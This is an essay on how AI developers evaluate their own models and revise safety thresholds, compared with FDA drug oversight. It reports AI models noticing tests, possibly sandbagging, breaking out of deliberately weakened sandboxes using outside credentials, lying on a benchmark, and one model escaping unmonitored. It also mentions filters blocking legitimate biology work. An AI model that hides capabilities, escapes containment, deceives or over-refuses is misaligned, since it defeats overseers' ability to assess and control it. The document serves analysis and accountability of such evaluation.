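Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each a C+ for risk assessment, Meta a D+ and xAI a D-. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The grade covers six things, including the range of dangerous abilities tested, how openly the company describes its elicitation methods, and whether outsiders test the model or check the company's own tests.

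Besides the lack of uplift trials, the reviewers found two omissions at nearly every company. Almost no company had a truly independent review of its evaluations, and developers often paid the outside testers who were involved. Companies also neglected the risks of using a model internally. Only OpenAI disclosed how its outside testing related to internal use, and it admitted that the testing was complete only after a period of broad internal use.

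The institute's staff collected public documents and sent the companies a survey of 35 questions. Reviewers graded the areas they knew, weighing the evidence as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades. It keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C+ reflects agreement or a split between a B and a D. The institute admits that it can't verify what companies claim and often can't distinguish poor testing from poor disclosure. A failing grade for Mistral or DeepSeek may therefore mean that the company tests its models but doesn't disclose the results. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so the grades don't reflect the system cards for GPT-6 Astra or Mythos 5.2.

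The three omissions are more useful than the letters because they are mostly checkable facts about what companies did. The lack of uplift trials is the most serious omission, since a trial would directly measure what the other biology tests measure only indirectly.

### Tests that models have outgrown

A developer can use a test to rule out danger only if a dangerous model would do noticeably better on it than a safe one. Once models score close to 100%, the test is saturated and can't show that a model is safe, or how much more capable it is than the last one.

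When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 3.7, it rightly said that LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions, was saturated and that it would no longer use the result to rule out danger. Stein-Perlman noticed that for the next generation of models, Anthropic didn't repeat the warning and reported only that the models were below the threshold.

Harder tests don't stay useful for long. Mythos 5.2 has nearly saturated ExploitBench, the hacking test on which GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. It also solved 341 (39%) of the 869 problems in another hacking test, ExploitGym. Some of those problems have no solution, so its share of the solvable ones is higher. In AI research, Mythos 5.2 solved a clear majority of problems that each represent about a month of unpublished academic work. Experts need a long time to write a harder test than this, and developers now release new models every few weeks.

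### Models that notice a test

A model that detects it is being tested might behave better than it would in real use, or it might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills, which researchers call sandbagging. Either would make the model look safer than it is.

Models seem to be detecting tests more often. Mythos 5.2 and its public version, Fable 5.2, flagged that they might be in a test more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic acknowledged that this makes the models' real-world behaviour harder to predict. OpenAI also saw more signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

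Counting how often a model says it suspects a test may not show how often it recognizes one. Claude Opus 4.6 voiced fewer such suspicions than its predecessor, but Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's finding that the model could often distinguish tests from real use without saying so. A developer that trained a model to stop voicing suspicion would lower the count but learn less about whether the model recognizes tests.

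One result for Mythos 5.2 shows how hard such tests are to interpret. Anthropic put models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, that it had deliberately weakened. Most tasks could be solved only by breaking out. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Mythos 5.2 may be better behaved, or it may have recognised that it was being tested. Opus 5.5 scored 3.3% while voicing suspicion less often, which suggests that at least some of the improvement is real, although Opus 5.5 could have been suspicious without saying so.

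Mowshowitz suspects that GPT-6.2 Astra was sandbagging on OpenAI's biology tests, which would explain why Sequitur found big improvements and OpenAI didn't. That is possible, but different tests often give different results even when a model isn't sandbagging. Testers also disagreed about the model's hacking ability. The UK's AI Security Institute placed it at the frontier, while the security firm Irregular saw no improvement over its predecessor.

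Artificial tests can also exaggerate danger. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, David Sacks, then President Trump's AI czar, complained that one test used a flawed method that seemed designed to get headlines. Séb Krier of Google DeepMind accused most papers on scheming (a model secretly working against its users) of cherry-picking. Both had reasons to want less alarm, but José Orallo, a Cambridge researcher who has worked on evaluation, also called the field a mess. If a model plays a villain because the scenario reads like a story, the tester learns little about what it would do in real use.

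Anthropic tries to get around these problems by monitoring models during training, reading records of their use inside the company, studying their internal workings and bringing in outside testers. The records of internal use are probably the most valuable, because the model is doing real work and there are fewer signs that it is being tested. But they show only dangers that come up in the company's own work, so they don't show how a model responds to someone trying to make a virus.

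### When a developer can't rule danger out

Saturation and detection both leave a developer with inconclusive results, so it has to risk either overestimating or underestimating the model's danger. In 2025, Anthropic couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 would give dangerous help with weapons, so it released the model with the stronger safeguards its policy required for models with that capability. OpenAI made a similar choice in August 2026, when it restricted work on Astra before it was sure the model was Critical.

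In June 2026, Anthropic wrote in its card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that the model fell short of its CB-2 threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September it judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 also fell short of CB-2, and gave the public version the same biological safeguards as before. According to a summary of the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic's policy since February has put less weight on ruling abilities in or out and more on judging the overall risk.

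Suppose that the 32 fits out of 100 mean a 32% chance that Anthropic has crossed the doubling threshold. If it assumes that it hasn't, it has a 32% chance of missing a real danger, and if it assumes that it has, it has a 68% chance of taking precautions too early. A company that goes by its best guess is treating these two mistakes as equally bad. But caution is the better choice if missing the danger is more than about twice as bad as taking needless precautions, which is very likely, since the danger is losing control of the pace of AI development.

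Needless precautions do some harm to customers. Anthropic admits that the filters on its public models block some harmless requests from people working in biology and security. It cut blocks by about 55% between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, and says the protection is just as strong. If so, the earlier filters were stopping a lot of legitimate work for no gain in safety. The company also loses business each time a filter blocks legitimate work, so it has much more reason to fix an overcautious filter than to recheck a verdict of "probably not".

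## How drug companies test their products and regulators judge the results

Drug companies also test their own products, and a bad result can cost them billions of dollars. But in the United States they don't have the final say on what the results mean. A company can't sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it, so it has to look for problems and share what it finds.

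### From the first trial to the pharmacy

A company that wants to try a new drug on people must first apply to the FDA, which can block the trial if it looks too dangerous. The company also writes a protocol, a plan that fixes in advance how the trial will work and which result will count as success. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) explains that a company must register with the FDA every trial it intends to use in an application for approval. The company must also name the exact methods it will use to collect and analyse the data, and later report the results by those methods.

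Requiring a company to name one measure of success before a trial stops it from searching the data afterward for a favorable result. Suppose a worthless drug has a 2.5% chance of beating a placebo (a dummy pill) by luck on any one measure. A company that could pick the best of 20 unrelated measures would have about a 40% chance of finding a "success". If it has to name one measure beforehand, the chance stays at 2.5%.

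In most large trials, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is taking the drug. This keeps their hopes from affecting the results, but it also hides harm, since a doctor whose patient has a heart attack can't tell whether the drug might be responsible. Many trials therefore have a data monitoring committee, a group of outside experts who can see the results for each group of patients while the trial is running and can recommend stopping it, though the company makes the final decision. Stopping a trial carelessly can leave data that nobody can interpret reliably, a criticism Nissen (2006) made in *ADAPT* of the way a trial of anti-inflammatory drugs against Alzheimer's disease ended early.

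Under the federal rule *IND safety reporting* (eCFR), the company must also tell the FDA within 15 days if it suspects that the drug caused a serious and unexpected reaction during the trial. The limit is 7 days if the reaction was fatal or life-threatening. It must report worrying findings from animal tests and from other people's studies too. A report is not an admission that the drug caused the reaction, and the company may say so, which reduces the legal risk of reporting.

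The company still has a lot of discretion. It decides whether there is evidence that the drug caused the reaction. "Unexpected" generally means missing from the brochure that the company gives the doctors running the trial. The 7-day period starts when the company first receives the information, but the 15-day period starts only when the company determines that the reaction qualifies. According to FDA's summary, both periods start at receipt, which is stricter than the rule. A company could delay a 15-day report by taking longer to make that determination, although the rule also requires it to investigate promptly.

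Common illnesses are harder to report because someone must first compare how often they occur in patients on the drug and in the other patients. One heart attack in a 60-year-old proves almost nothing about a drug, so the company has to report heart attacks only if they happen more often among patients on the drug.

When the company applies for approval, it sends the FDA the raw data as well as its conclusions, and FDA statisticians run their own analyses. The company must keep reporting safety problems after the drug goes on sale. Doctors and patients can also send in reports, but *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (2026) cites an estimate that more than 90% of serious reactions never reach these voluntary systems. The systems are particularly bad at detecting a rise in a common problem, such as heart attacks.

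### What the FDA saw and what doctors read

Turner and colleagues used the FDA's files to check what medical journals had published about antidepressants. They found all 74 registered trials of 12 of these drugs, approved between 1987 and 2004. The trials had 12,564 patients in total. The researchers searched for an article on each trial and asked the manufacturer when they couldn't find one. They then compared the FDA's verdict on each trial with the result presented first in the article.

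The FDA judged 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of those. It judged the other 36 negative or questionable. Journals never published 22 of these, published 11 as if they were positive, and published 3 as negative or questionable. As a result, 94% of the published trials appeared positive, while the FDA had judged only 51% of all the trials positive. Nine of the 11 misleading articles omitted the result that the protocol had named as the main one.

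The drugs also looked about a third more effective in the journals than in the FDA's files, with an average benefit over placebo of 0.41 standard deviations rather than 0.31. Each drug still beat placebo when Turner and colleagues combined all its trials. The missing trials misled doctors about how well the drugs worked, but not the FDA, which had all 74.

Turner and colleagues couldn't tell whether the companies had failed to submit the missing trials or the journals had rejected them. They also looked only at whether the drugs worked. Harms are easier to hide, because someone has to decide what to call them. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* (2011) describes how researchers recorded suicidal thoughts and suicide attempts by patients on antidepressants as "emotional lability" or as patients dropping out. A regulator with the raw data can correct such labels,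 but only if it checks them against that data.

A 2022 follow-up by Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, checked 30 trials of four newer antidepressants and found that reporting had improved. Journals accurately reported all 15 positive trials and 7 of the 15 negative ones, or 47%, compared with 11% of negative trials for the older drugs on a slightly revised count. The exaggeration of the drugs' benefit was half what it had been for the older drugs.

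For vilazodone, one of the four, the FDA saw seven trials, two positive and five negative. It approved the drug anyway in 2011, presumably because it thought two positive trials were enough. Journals still published only the positive trials, so a doctor reading the journals would not have known that five had failed.

Two changes probably explain much of the improvement. In 2005, leading journals began refusing to publish trials that had not been publicly registered in advance, and a 2007 law required companies to register trials and post results. Enforcement of the law has been weak, with more than $5 billion in fines uncollected. Turner and colleagues also suggest that companies may have improved partly because they expected to get caught, since lawsuits and studies like the 2008 one had drawn attention to missing trials.

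### Vioxx

Merck's painkiller Vioxx is a harder test of the system because its danger emerged after FDA approval. According to the FDA's *Vioxx (rofecoxib) Questions and Answers* (2004), about 5,000 patients had taken the drug before it was approved in May 1999, with no sign of extra heart attacks or strokes. Merck then ran a larger trial, VIGOR, to show that Vioxx was gentler on the stomach than naproxen, an older painkiller.

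The trial had most of the recommended safeguards. *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen* (Bombardier, Laine and colleagues, November 2000) reports that it had 8,076 patients and an independent board to monitor their safety. Only 2 of the 14 people on the committee overseeing the trial worked for Merck. Patients on Vioxx had about half as many serious stomach problems as those on naproxen, but 0.4% had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of the naproxen group.

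Bombardier and colleagues described this as a lower rate on naproxen rather than a higher rate on Vioxx, and Merck argued that naproxen protects the heart. Merck had some grounds for this. Naproxen makes blood less likely to clot and Vioxx doesn't, and the researchers had considered before the trial that patients on older painkillers might have fewer heart problems. But naproxen would have had to prevent four in five heart attacks to explain the whole gap. There were so few heart attacks that the real gap could have been much smaller, in which case naproxen would have needed to prevent only about 40%. VIGOR had no placebo group, so nobody could tell from it whether naproxen was preventing heart attacks or Vioxx was causing them.

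The published article also left out three heart attacks, all among patients on Vioxx. In *Expression of Concern*, Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen (2005), editors of the journal that published the article, recalculated the risk with these included. There were 20 heart attacks on Vioxx and 4 on naproxen, making the risk 5 times as high rather than 4.25. A memo from July 2000 showed that at least two of the article's authors had known about the three heart attacks more than four months before publication. The editors also found that other data on heart problems had been deleted two days before the article was first submitted.

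Merck replied that the three heart attacks happened after a cut-off date fixed in advance. It also said it had told the FDA about them in 2000 and presented them publicly in February 2001, according to ABC News' *Doctors Upset Over Latest Vioxx Revelation*. The editors agree that the FDA published updated figures in 2001. So the regulator had the full count, as it did with the antidepressants, while readers of the journal did not. Protocols fix cut-off dates in advance to stop companies from picking good results, but this date gave Merck a reason to leave out bad ones.

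Even with the full count, the FDA acted slowly. It received VIGOR in June 2000, and its advisers discussed the trial the following February. In September 2001 it sent Merck a warning letter accusing the company of a promotional campaign that "minimizes the potentially serious cardiovascular findings", according to the law firm Saunders Lawyers' *Recall Timeline*. The new safety information reached the drug's label in April 2002, 22 months after the FDA had received it. Scientists had urged the FDA to demand further safety trials, according to *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance* (2022), but the agency required only precautions on the label.

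The answer came from APPROVe, a trial Merck was running to find out whether Vioxx prevents growths in the colon. It compared Vioxx with a placebo, so Merck couldn't explain a difference in heart problems by saying the other drug protected the heart. The trial's monitoring board recommended stopping the trial, and on 30 September 2004 Merck withdrew Vioxx worldwide. The drug had earned $2.5 billion in 2003, according to The Pharma Letter. The FDA had not asked for the withdrawal and had not yet reviewed the data in depth.

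The FDA said the board hadn't stopped the trial sooner because the first 18 months showed no extra risk. That explanation weakened in 2006, when the journal that published APPROVe corrected the article and the journal's statistical consultant said that nobody could conclude from the data that shorter use was safe (NEJM Clinician, 2006).

More than 80 million people had taken Vioxx. The 2026 study estimates that the drug caused about 1.3 million extra heart attacks or strokes, by multiplying that number by APPROVe's rate of 16 per 1,000 patients. This is probably much too high, because APPROVe tested three years of treatment and many people took Vioxx only briefly for acute pain. But even a tenth of the estimate, about 130,000 heart attacks or strokes, would be a disaster.

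Merck has always denied wrongdoing over Vioxx. Heinley (2006), writing for the company in *Merck's Actions Surrounding Vioxx*, called any suggestion of impropriety "simply false" and described its marketing as balanced and accurate. Prospect's *How Merck made a killing*, which draws on 20 million pages of internal documents, argues that a drug company's ability to regulate itself can break down when big profits are at stake. Kravitz (2006), in *Author's Reply*, doesn't accuse Merck of misconduct but thinks its marketing claimed more than the science supported.

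Merck's best defence is that it gave up a product worth billions without an order from the FDA. But by then the evidence was overwhelming, and Merck had kept selling the drug for four years, relying on an explanation about naproxen that a placebo trial could have tested. Kravitz's criticism seems fair even if everyone at Merck sincerely believed that explanation.

### Why the safeguards worked better before approval

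The most powerful safeguard is that a company can't sell a drug without approval, so an unanswered question before then costs it money. If VIGOR had come before approval, the FDA could have refused to approve Vioxx until Merck ran a placebo trial, and Merck would have had a strong reason to run it quickly. Because Vioxx was already approved, Merck could keep selling it while the question remained open, and at the 2003 rate those sales were about $48 million a week. In 2007 Congress gave the FDA the power to order new safety studies and label changes, which helps, but a company still earns money from the drug while the studies are under way.

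The raw data let the FDA count all the heart attacks. But the data could show only how Vioxx compared with naproxen, because Merck had chosen that comparison for the trial. Registration prevented Merck from hiding the trial from the FDA, but it couldn't make the FDA act on the result.

The monitoring committees did as well as their expertise and their trials' designs allowed. VIGOR's committee had rheumatologists, gastroenterologists and a biostatistician. A reply to *What have we learnt from Vioxx?*, an article critical of Merck, rightly defended these members as suited to a study of stomach problems in arthritis patients. But the danger turned out to be in the heart, and the list includes no heart specialist.

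### Which safeguards exist for AI models

AI developers have some weaker versions of these safeguards. Their safety frameworks name dangers in advance, a bit like a protocol, but usually don't specify which test result would count as dangerous. No regulator keeps a full list of the tests developers run. If a developer ran five biology tests and published four, outsiders would probably never know. Turner and colleagues could count the missing antidepressant trials because the FDA had a full list.

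Outside reviewers such as METR have seen some raw data, but only on terms the developer agreed to. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group does roughly what a drug trial's monitoring committee does, except that its members work for OpenAI. Some laws now set deadlines for reporting AI incidents, but there is no equivalent of FDA approval for AI models.

Copying the FDA's whole system would be difficult because no ethical trial can count how many attackers a model would help, the way a drug trial can count heart attacks among the people who take the drug. A regulator that had to approve each model would rely on the same indirect tests that developers use now. Long trials would also be hard to fit between model releases. VIGOR followed its patients for a median of nine months, while OpenAI and Anthropic each released a successor to their September 2026 flagship models by November.

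Registration would be the easiest part of drug regulation for AI developers to copy. Before testing a model, a developer could give an outside body a list of its planned tests and the scores it would consider dangerous. This would take little effort, and the list could stay confidential until the model's release. Registration wouldn't force a developer to act on a bad score, but it would reveal missing results and any thresholds changed after the scores came in.

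## Who sets the danger thresholds and who can change them

An AI developer sets its own danger thresholds, whereas a drug company has to meet the FDA's standard. The developer publishes these thresholds in a safety framework, along with what it will do when a model reaches them. It can also rewrite the framework, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have done so as their models were getting close to the thresholds.

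### How OpenAI's framework works

Under its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI closely tracks three abilities: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, breaking into computers, and speeding up AI research, which OpenAI calls self-improvement. It tracks an ability this closely only if tests can measure it and it could plausibly cause severe harm that people couldn't already cause with the tools of 2021. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to repair.

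Each ability has two thresholds. A model is "High" if it makes an existing danger significantly worse, and "Critical" if it creates a new kind of danger. In biology, a High model could help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. A Critical model could help an expert develop a new agent as dangerous as the worst known ones, or could make a weapon by itself if someone connected it to the right equipment. In AI research, a High model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a good mid-career engineer as an assistant. One way for a model to be Critical is to make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months.

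Companies can set very different thresholds for the same danger. If AI tripled the pace of progress at both Anthropic and OpenAI, Anthropic would be over its doubling threshold, but OpenAI might not have reached its Critical threshold, although the two companies measure from different starting points.

OpenAI can't release a High model without safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and a Critical model needs such safeguards during development too. OpenAI's 2025 rules give several pages of examples of suitable safeguards and ways to test them for High models, but none for Critical models. They only require development to halt until OpenAI has specified some. OpenAI didn't work out what those safeguards should be until August 2026, when it already had a model that might be Critical.

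The people who apply the thresholds also control their wording. The Safety Advisory Group approves the scenarios behind the thresholds and reviews any proposed change to the framework. Changes go through the same steps as a release, so the chief executive, subject to the board, decides whether a model is safe enough and what standard it must meet. Employees can ask for a summary of the group's recommendation and report suspected violations, but the company investigates those reports itself.

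OpenAI has stricter rules for changing its Frontier Governance Framework, a legal document it published in May 2026, than for changing its Preparedness Framework. Its legal department oversees changes to the Governance Framework, and material changes go before the board's safety committee. OpenAI promises to publish those material changes, with reasons, within 30 days, but makes no such promise about the Preparedness Framework. The Governance Framework's top cyber tier has the same definition as the Preparedness Framework's Critical tier, but it leaves out the rule about halting development. That rule, OpenAI's strongest commitment, is in the Preparedness Framework, which the company can change with less explanation.

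### Who decides at the other companies

At most other companies, it is hard to tell from the framework who makes the final decision. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gives quotations and reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can check them. Anthropic got the highest total, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the highest score on every criterion would get 54%.

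Governance had the widest gap between best and typical practice. A company that copied the best governance practices would score 75%, but the median score was 20%. Only Anthropic described in detail something like an executive in charge of risk. Microsoft, Cohere and G42 mentioned a related role, and the other eight companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, got zero. Seven of the twelve got zero for internal audit. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as pausing development, and left unclear who could make or veto the final decision. OpenAI is clearer than most, because it names the chief executive.

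These scores are a bit harsh. The scorers work at SaferAI, a nonprofit, and one of them had led the work on the standard they used. They accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They also scored what companies wrote rather than what the companies did, so a company could raise its score by writing more. The 34% is for Anthropic's policy before the company rewrote it in 2026. But the finding about vetoes doesn't depend on the scoring, and it is the one that matters most when a model is close to a threshold.

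### What OpenAI may do if a rival goes first

The April 2025 framework replaced a simpler rule. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously promised not to release any model that presented more than a "medium risk". Under the new framework, it could release a model rated High if the safeguards were good enough.

The change was probably smaller than it sounds. Under the old approach, OpenAI re-ran its danger tests on the model with its safeguards in place, so a very capable model could presumably still be rated "medium" because it refused to help. OpenAI called this approach flawed and decided to assess each safeguard more thoroughly instead. It had a good technical reason to switch, since a model that refuses a test question may still answer a cleverer version of it.

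OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion under the framework. It argued that persuasion doesn't fit its definition of severe harm, and said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would handle the risk in other ways, such as restricting the use of its tools in political campaigns.

The most controversial change lets OpenAI lower the safeguards it requires for an ability if another developer releases a model that is High or Critical in that ability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the rival has done this, and judge that lowering its own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

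OpenAI argues that a rival's unprotected model makes the world more dangerous and reduces how much harm OpenAI's own safeguards can prevent. This is a better argument than saying a rival would release anyway, because OpenAI can use the clause only after a rival has released such a model.

However, OpenAI itself judges how dangerous the rival's model is and whether the overall risk would increase. It is also easy to have stronger safeguards than a rival that has hardly any. If every company had such a clause, one careless developer could allow all the others to lower their safeguards almost to its level. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards everywhere.

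The announcement is the best part of the clause, because outsiders would at least know that OpenAI had used the clause. But a rival's release may also affect OpenAI's decisions without an announcement. When the advisory group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, how much risk other companies' models already create.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

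A company can also change what a rule requires without changing its wording. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, alleges that OpenAI broke its own framework by not having the required safeguards against misalignment, meaning the model itself acting harmfully.

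Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* gives the group's account. OpenAI wrote in the introduction to its safety report that it was activating the safeguards that go with a High rating, but acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. In its defense, it called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards against misalignment were meant only for models that can also work for long periods without human direction, an ability it had no robust way to test. Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, concluded that the wording wasn't ambiguous.

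The framework mostly supports the critics. It requires safeguards against misalignment if OpenAI uses a High cyber model on a large scale internally, with no condition about working alone. OpenAI's position has some support in the framework's explanation of why such models are dangerous, which mentions long periods of independent work. But the framework already allows for this argument, because OpenAI can meet the misalignment requirement by showing that the model can't act on its own. The evidence the framework suggests is a test of that ability, which OpenAI couldn't test robustly. Without that evidence, the requirement should have applied.

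OpenAI was cautious when it rated the model High but lenient about what that rating required. Someone who checked only the rating would have missed the leniency, and nobody outside OpenAI had the authority to settle the dispute before the release.

Gallagher describes similar behaviour at xAI, which had set a numerical limit. In August 2025 xAI published a rule against releasing any model that lies more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%, and argued that the rule didn't apply to a coding model. The numerical limit didn't prevent the release, but it made the breach easy to see. xAI's later Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49%.

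Google's case is less clear. Google DeepMind promises new evaluations when an update materially improves performance. In February 2026, Google updated the Deep Think mode of Gemini 3, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. A spokesperson told the Midas Project that the evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro still applied, and later that Google had also done others. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which suggests that Deep Think had already been running on a new model. If so, Google had tested the new model but had told the public about tests of an older one.

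### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to putting certain safeguards in place or pausing if a model reached a certain level of ability. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said the old version had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", but he doesn't think Anthropic gave in to it. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company couldn't make commitments on its own while competitors were "blazing ahead".

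Karnofsky's argument is the better one. If an alarming result can stop a company's best product, everyone there has a reason to hope for a reassuring one, and the people who interpret the tests know it. They can be more honest if less depends on the result. But Anthropic could have got the same benefit and kept its pledge to pause by letting an outsider judge the results. Karnofsky has shown that a company shouldn't judge its own models when it stands to lose from the result, which is as much a reason to give the judging to someone else as to drop the pledge.

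Kaplan argues that a company that stops alone loses ground. That argument is unrelated to testing, and it would justify dropping almost any expensive promise, however dangerous the models were. The argument wasn't new in 2026. Gallagher quotes Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient".

Anthropic now relies more on goals and less on conditions. In February 2026 it set a goal of building an internal system that could find ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its public bounty programme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it reached this goal on 6 October, almost three months early. The company keeps an archive of its former goals, so outsiders can easily see what it has changed. But the goal, as worded,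 didn't make any model's release depend on reaching it.

Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate, has criticised Anthropic for abandoning its commitment to slow down or stop on its own. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered with a list of decisions that had cost the company money, such as delaying Mythos and filtering biological requests very aggressively. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz accepts that these were costly but says that in several cases other considerations had left Anthropic little choice. The list is decent evidence that Anthropic cares about safety, but it is less useful for predicting when the company would stop.

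Anthropic has also revised individual thresholds. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for automating AI research and for developing novel biological and chemical weapons, the two that its models were closest to. This looks suspicious, but Anthropic still declared in November that it had met the research threshold under the new wording. According to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of a Financial Times report, the company then activated part of its policy.

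### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

OpenAI wrote in its 2025 framework that it expected to update the framework again before any model reached Critical. On 18 August 2026, eleven days after announcing that Astra might be Critical, OpenAI said it would revise the framework and involve outside organisations.

OpenAI gave two reasons, Astra's abilities and the break-in at Hugging Face. The break-in exposed a gap in OpenAI's monitoring, which had focused on the work the company considered riskiest. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said the model that escaped wasn't being monitored because OpenAI had underestimated what it could do. OpenAI now monitors all training and testing in which its most capable models use tools, and estimates that this increases the computing power needed for that work by about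 20%. The added monitoring suggests that OpenAI wasn't just looking for an excuse to relax its rules.

OpenAI does not seem to have published a new version of the framework by mid-November, and it has rated Astra and a later model, GPT-6 Cyber, Critical under the old one. It gave GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of vetted customers on 5 November. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that the model found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser.

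Some of what the new version might contain is already company practice. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI said it requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before release. It has also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system's risk is acceptable. But it wrote that its decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, whereas the 2025 framework has the group review every release it covers. This may be loose wording, and a new framework would settle it.

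It is also unclear who maintains the framework. The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

### Learning or moving the line

A company has good reason to revise its safety framework as it learns more, since nobody in 2023 could have written ideal rules for the models of 2026. The policy analyst Dean Ball argues that the technology is changing too fast for governments to write the technical standards instead. OpenAI's 2025 rewrite improved its framework in some ways. A tentative review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, praised the new version's clearer thinking about how tests and safeguards fit together and its attention to misaligned models inside the company, but concluded that the framework "isn't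 much of a commitment".

But a company that wanted to get around its own limit could give the same reasons. So can a bank that changes its risk model while a portfolio is over its limit, as JPMorgan did in 2012. Stelling and colleagues found that some AI companies had weakened commitments without clear justification. They point out that without a log of changes and reasons, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is adapting its commitments or retreating from them.

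The timing of a revision may not reveal a company's motive. OpenAI made its rule about High models more flexible in April 2025, and by June, according to OpenAI, its models were approaching High in biology. A company trying to avoid its limit would change the rule around then, but a sensible company would also check then whether the rule made sense.

The direction of the changes is more informative. A company that is learning should sometimes find that its rules were too loose, as OpenAI did with its monitoring. But the AI Safety Index recorded that four companies all weakened their pause commitments. If each company had independently been equally likely to strengthen or weaken its commitment, the chance of all four weakening theirs would be one in 16. The real chance is higher because the companies watch each other and face similar problems. Even so, competition explains the pattern better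 than four companies separately discovering that pausing was a bad idea.

It also matters whether a developer changes its rules because of danger or because following them would put it at a disadvantage. OpenAI objected to its old way of testing safeguards on grounds of measuring danger, while Kaplan justified dropping the pause by the disadvantage of stopping alone. Anthropic's rewrite therefore partly relaxed the standard, although the company was open about why. OpenAI's position in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex looks more like relaxing the standard than learning about danger, because the company adopted the lenient reading when the rule first applied to one of its models. With Astra, OpenAI left the threshold unchanged and declared that the model had crossed it.

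Companies could easily provide better evidence of why they change their thresholds. Whenever a company revises its framework, it could publish what the old and new versions would each require for its most capable model. If the old version would have stopped the model and the new one doesn't, readers should expect strong evidence that the old threshold was wrong. Companies could also apply looser rules only to models that they haven't started training. Loosening a rule then wouldn't help a company release a model it was already developing, and a company that had honestly learned something would lose little by waiting.

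Another solution is for someone other than the developers to write the thresholds. Gallagher points out that an independent board, overseen by a federal regulator, writes the accounting rules that auditors check American companies against. In December 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that the industry adopt common capability thresholds and that developers show their safeguards are sufficient before crossing each one. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that they want to measure capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text.

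Shared thresholds would weaken Kaplan's argument, because a company that stopped at a shared threshold would not be stopping alone. A single company would also find it harder to change a threshold that its rivals were using. But perplexity is only loosely related to danger, since a developer could train a model to be much better at hacking without making it much better at predicting text.

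## Banks' internal risk models and the 2012 JPMorgan London Whale losses

Large banks also estimate their own risk, and since the late 1990s regulators have let them use those estimates to calculate how much capital their trading requires. Capital is the shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. A bank that needs less capital can do more business with the same money, so it gains from a low estimate of its risk, much as an AI developer gains from a reassuring test. But a bank's model predicts how much the bank might lose the next day, and the bank knows its actual loss by the end of that day.

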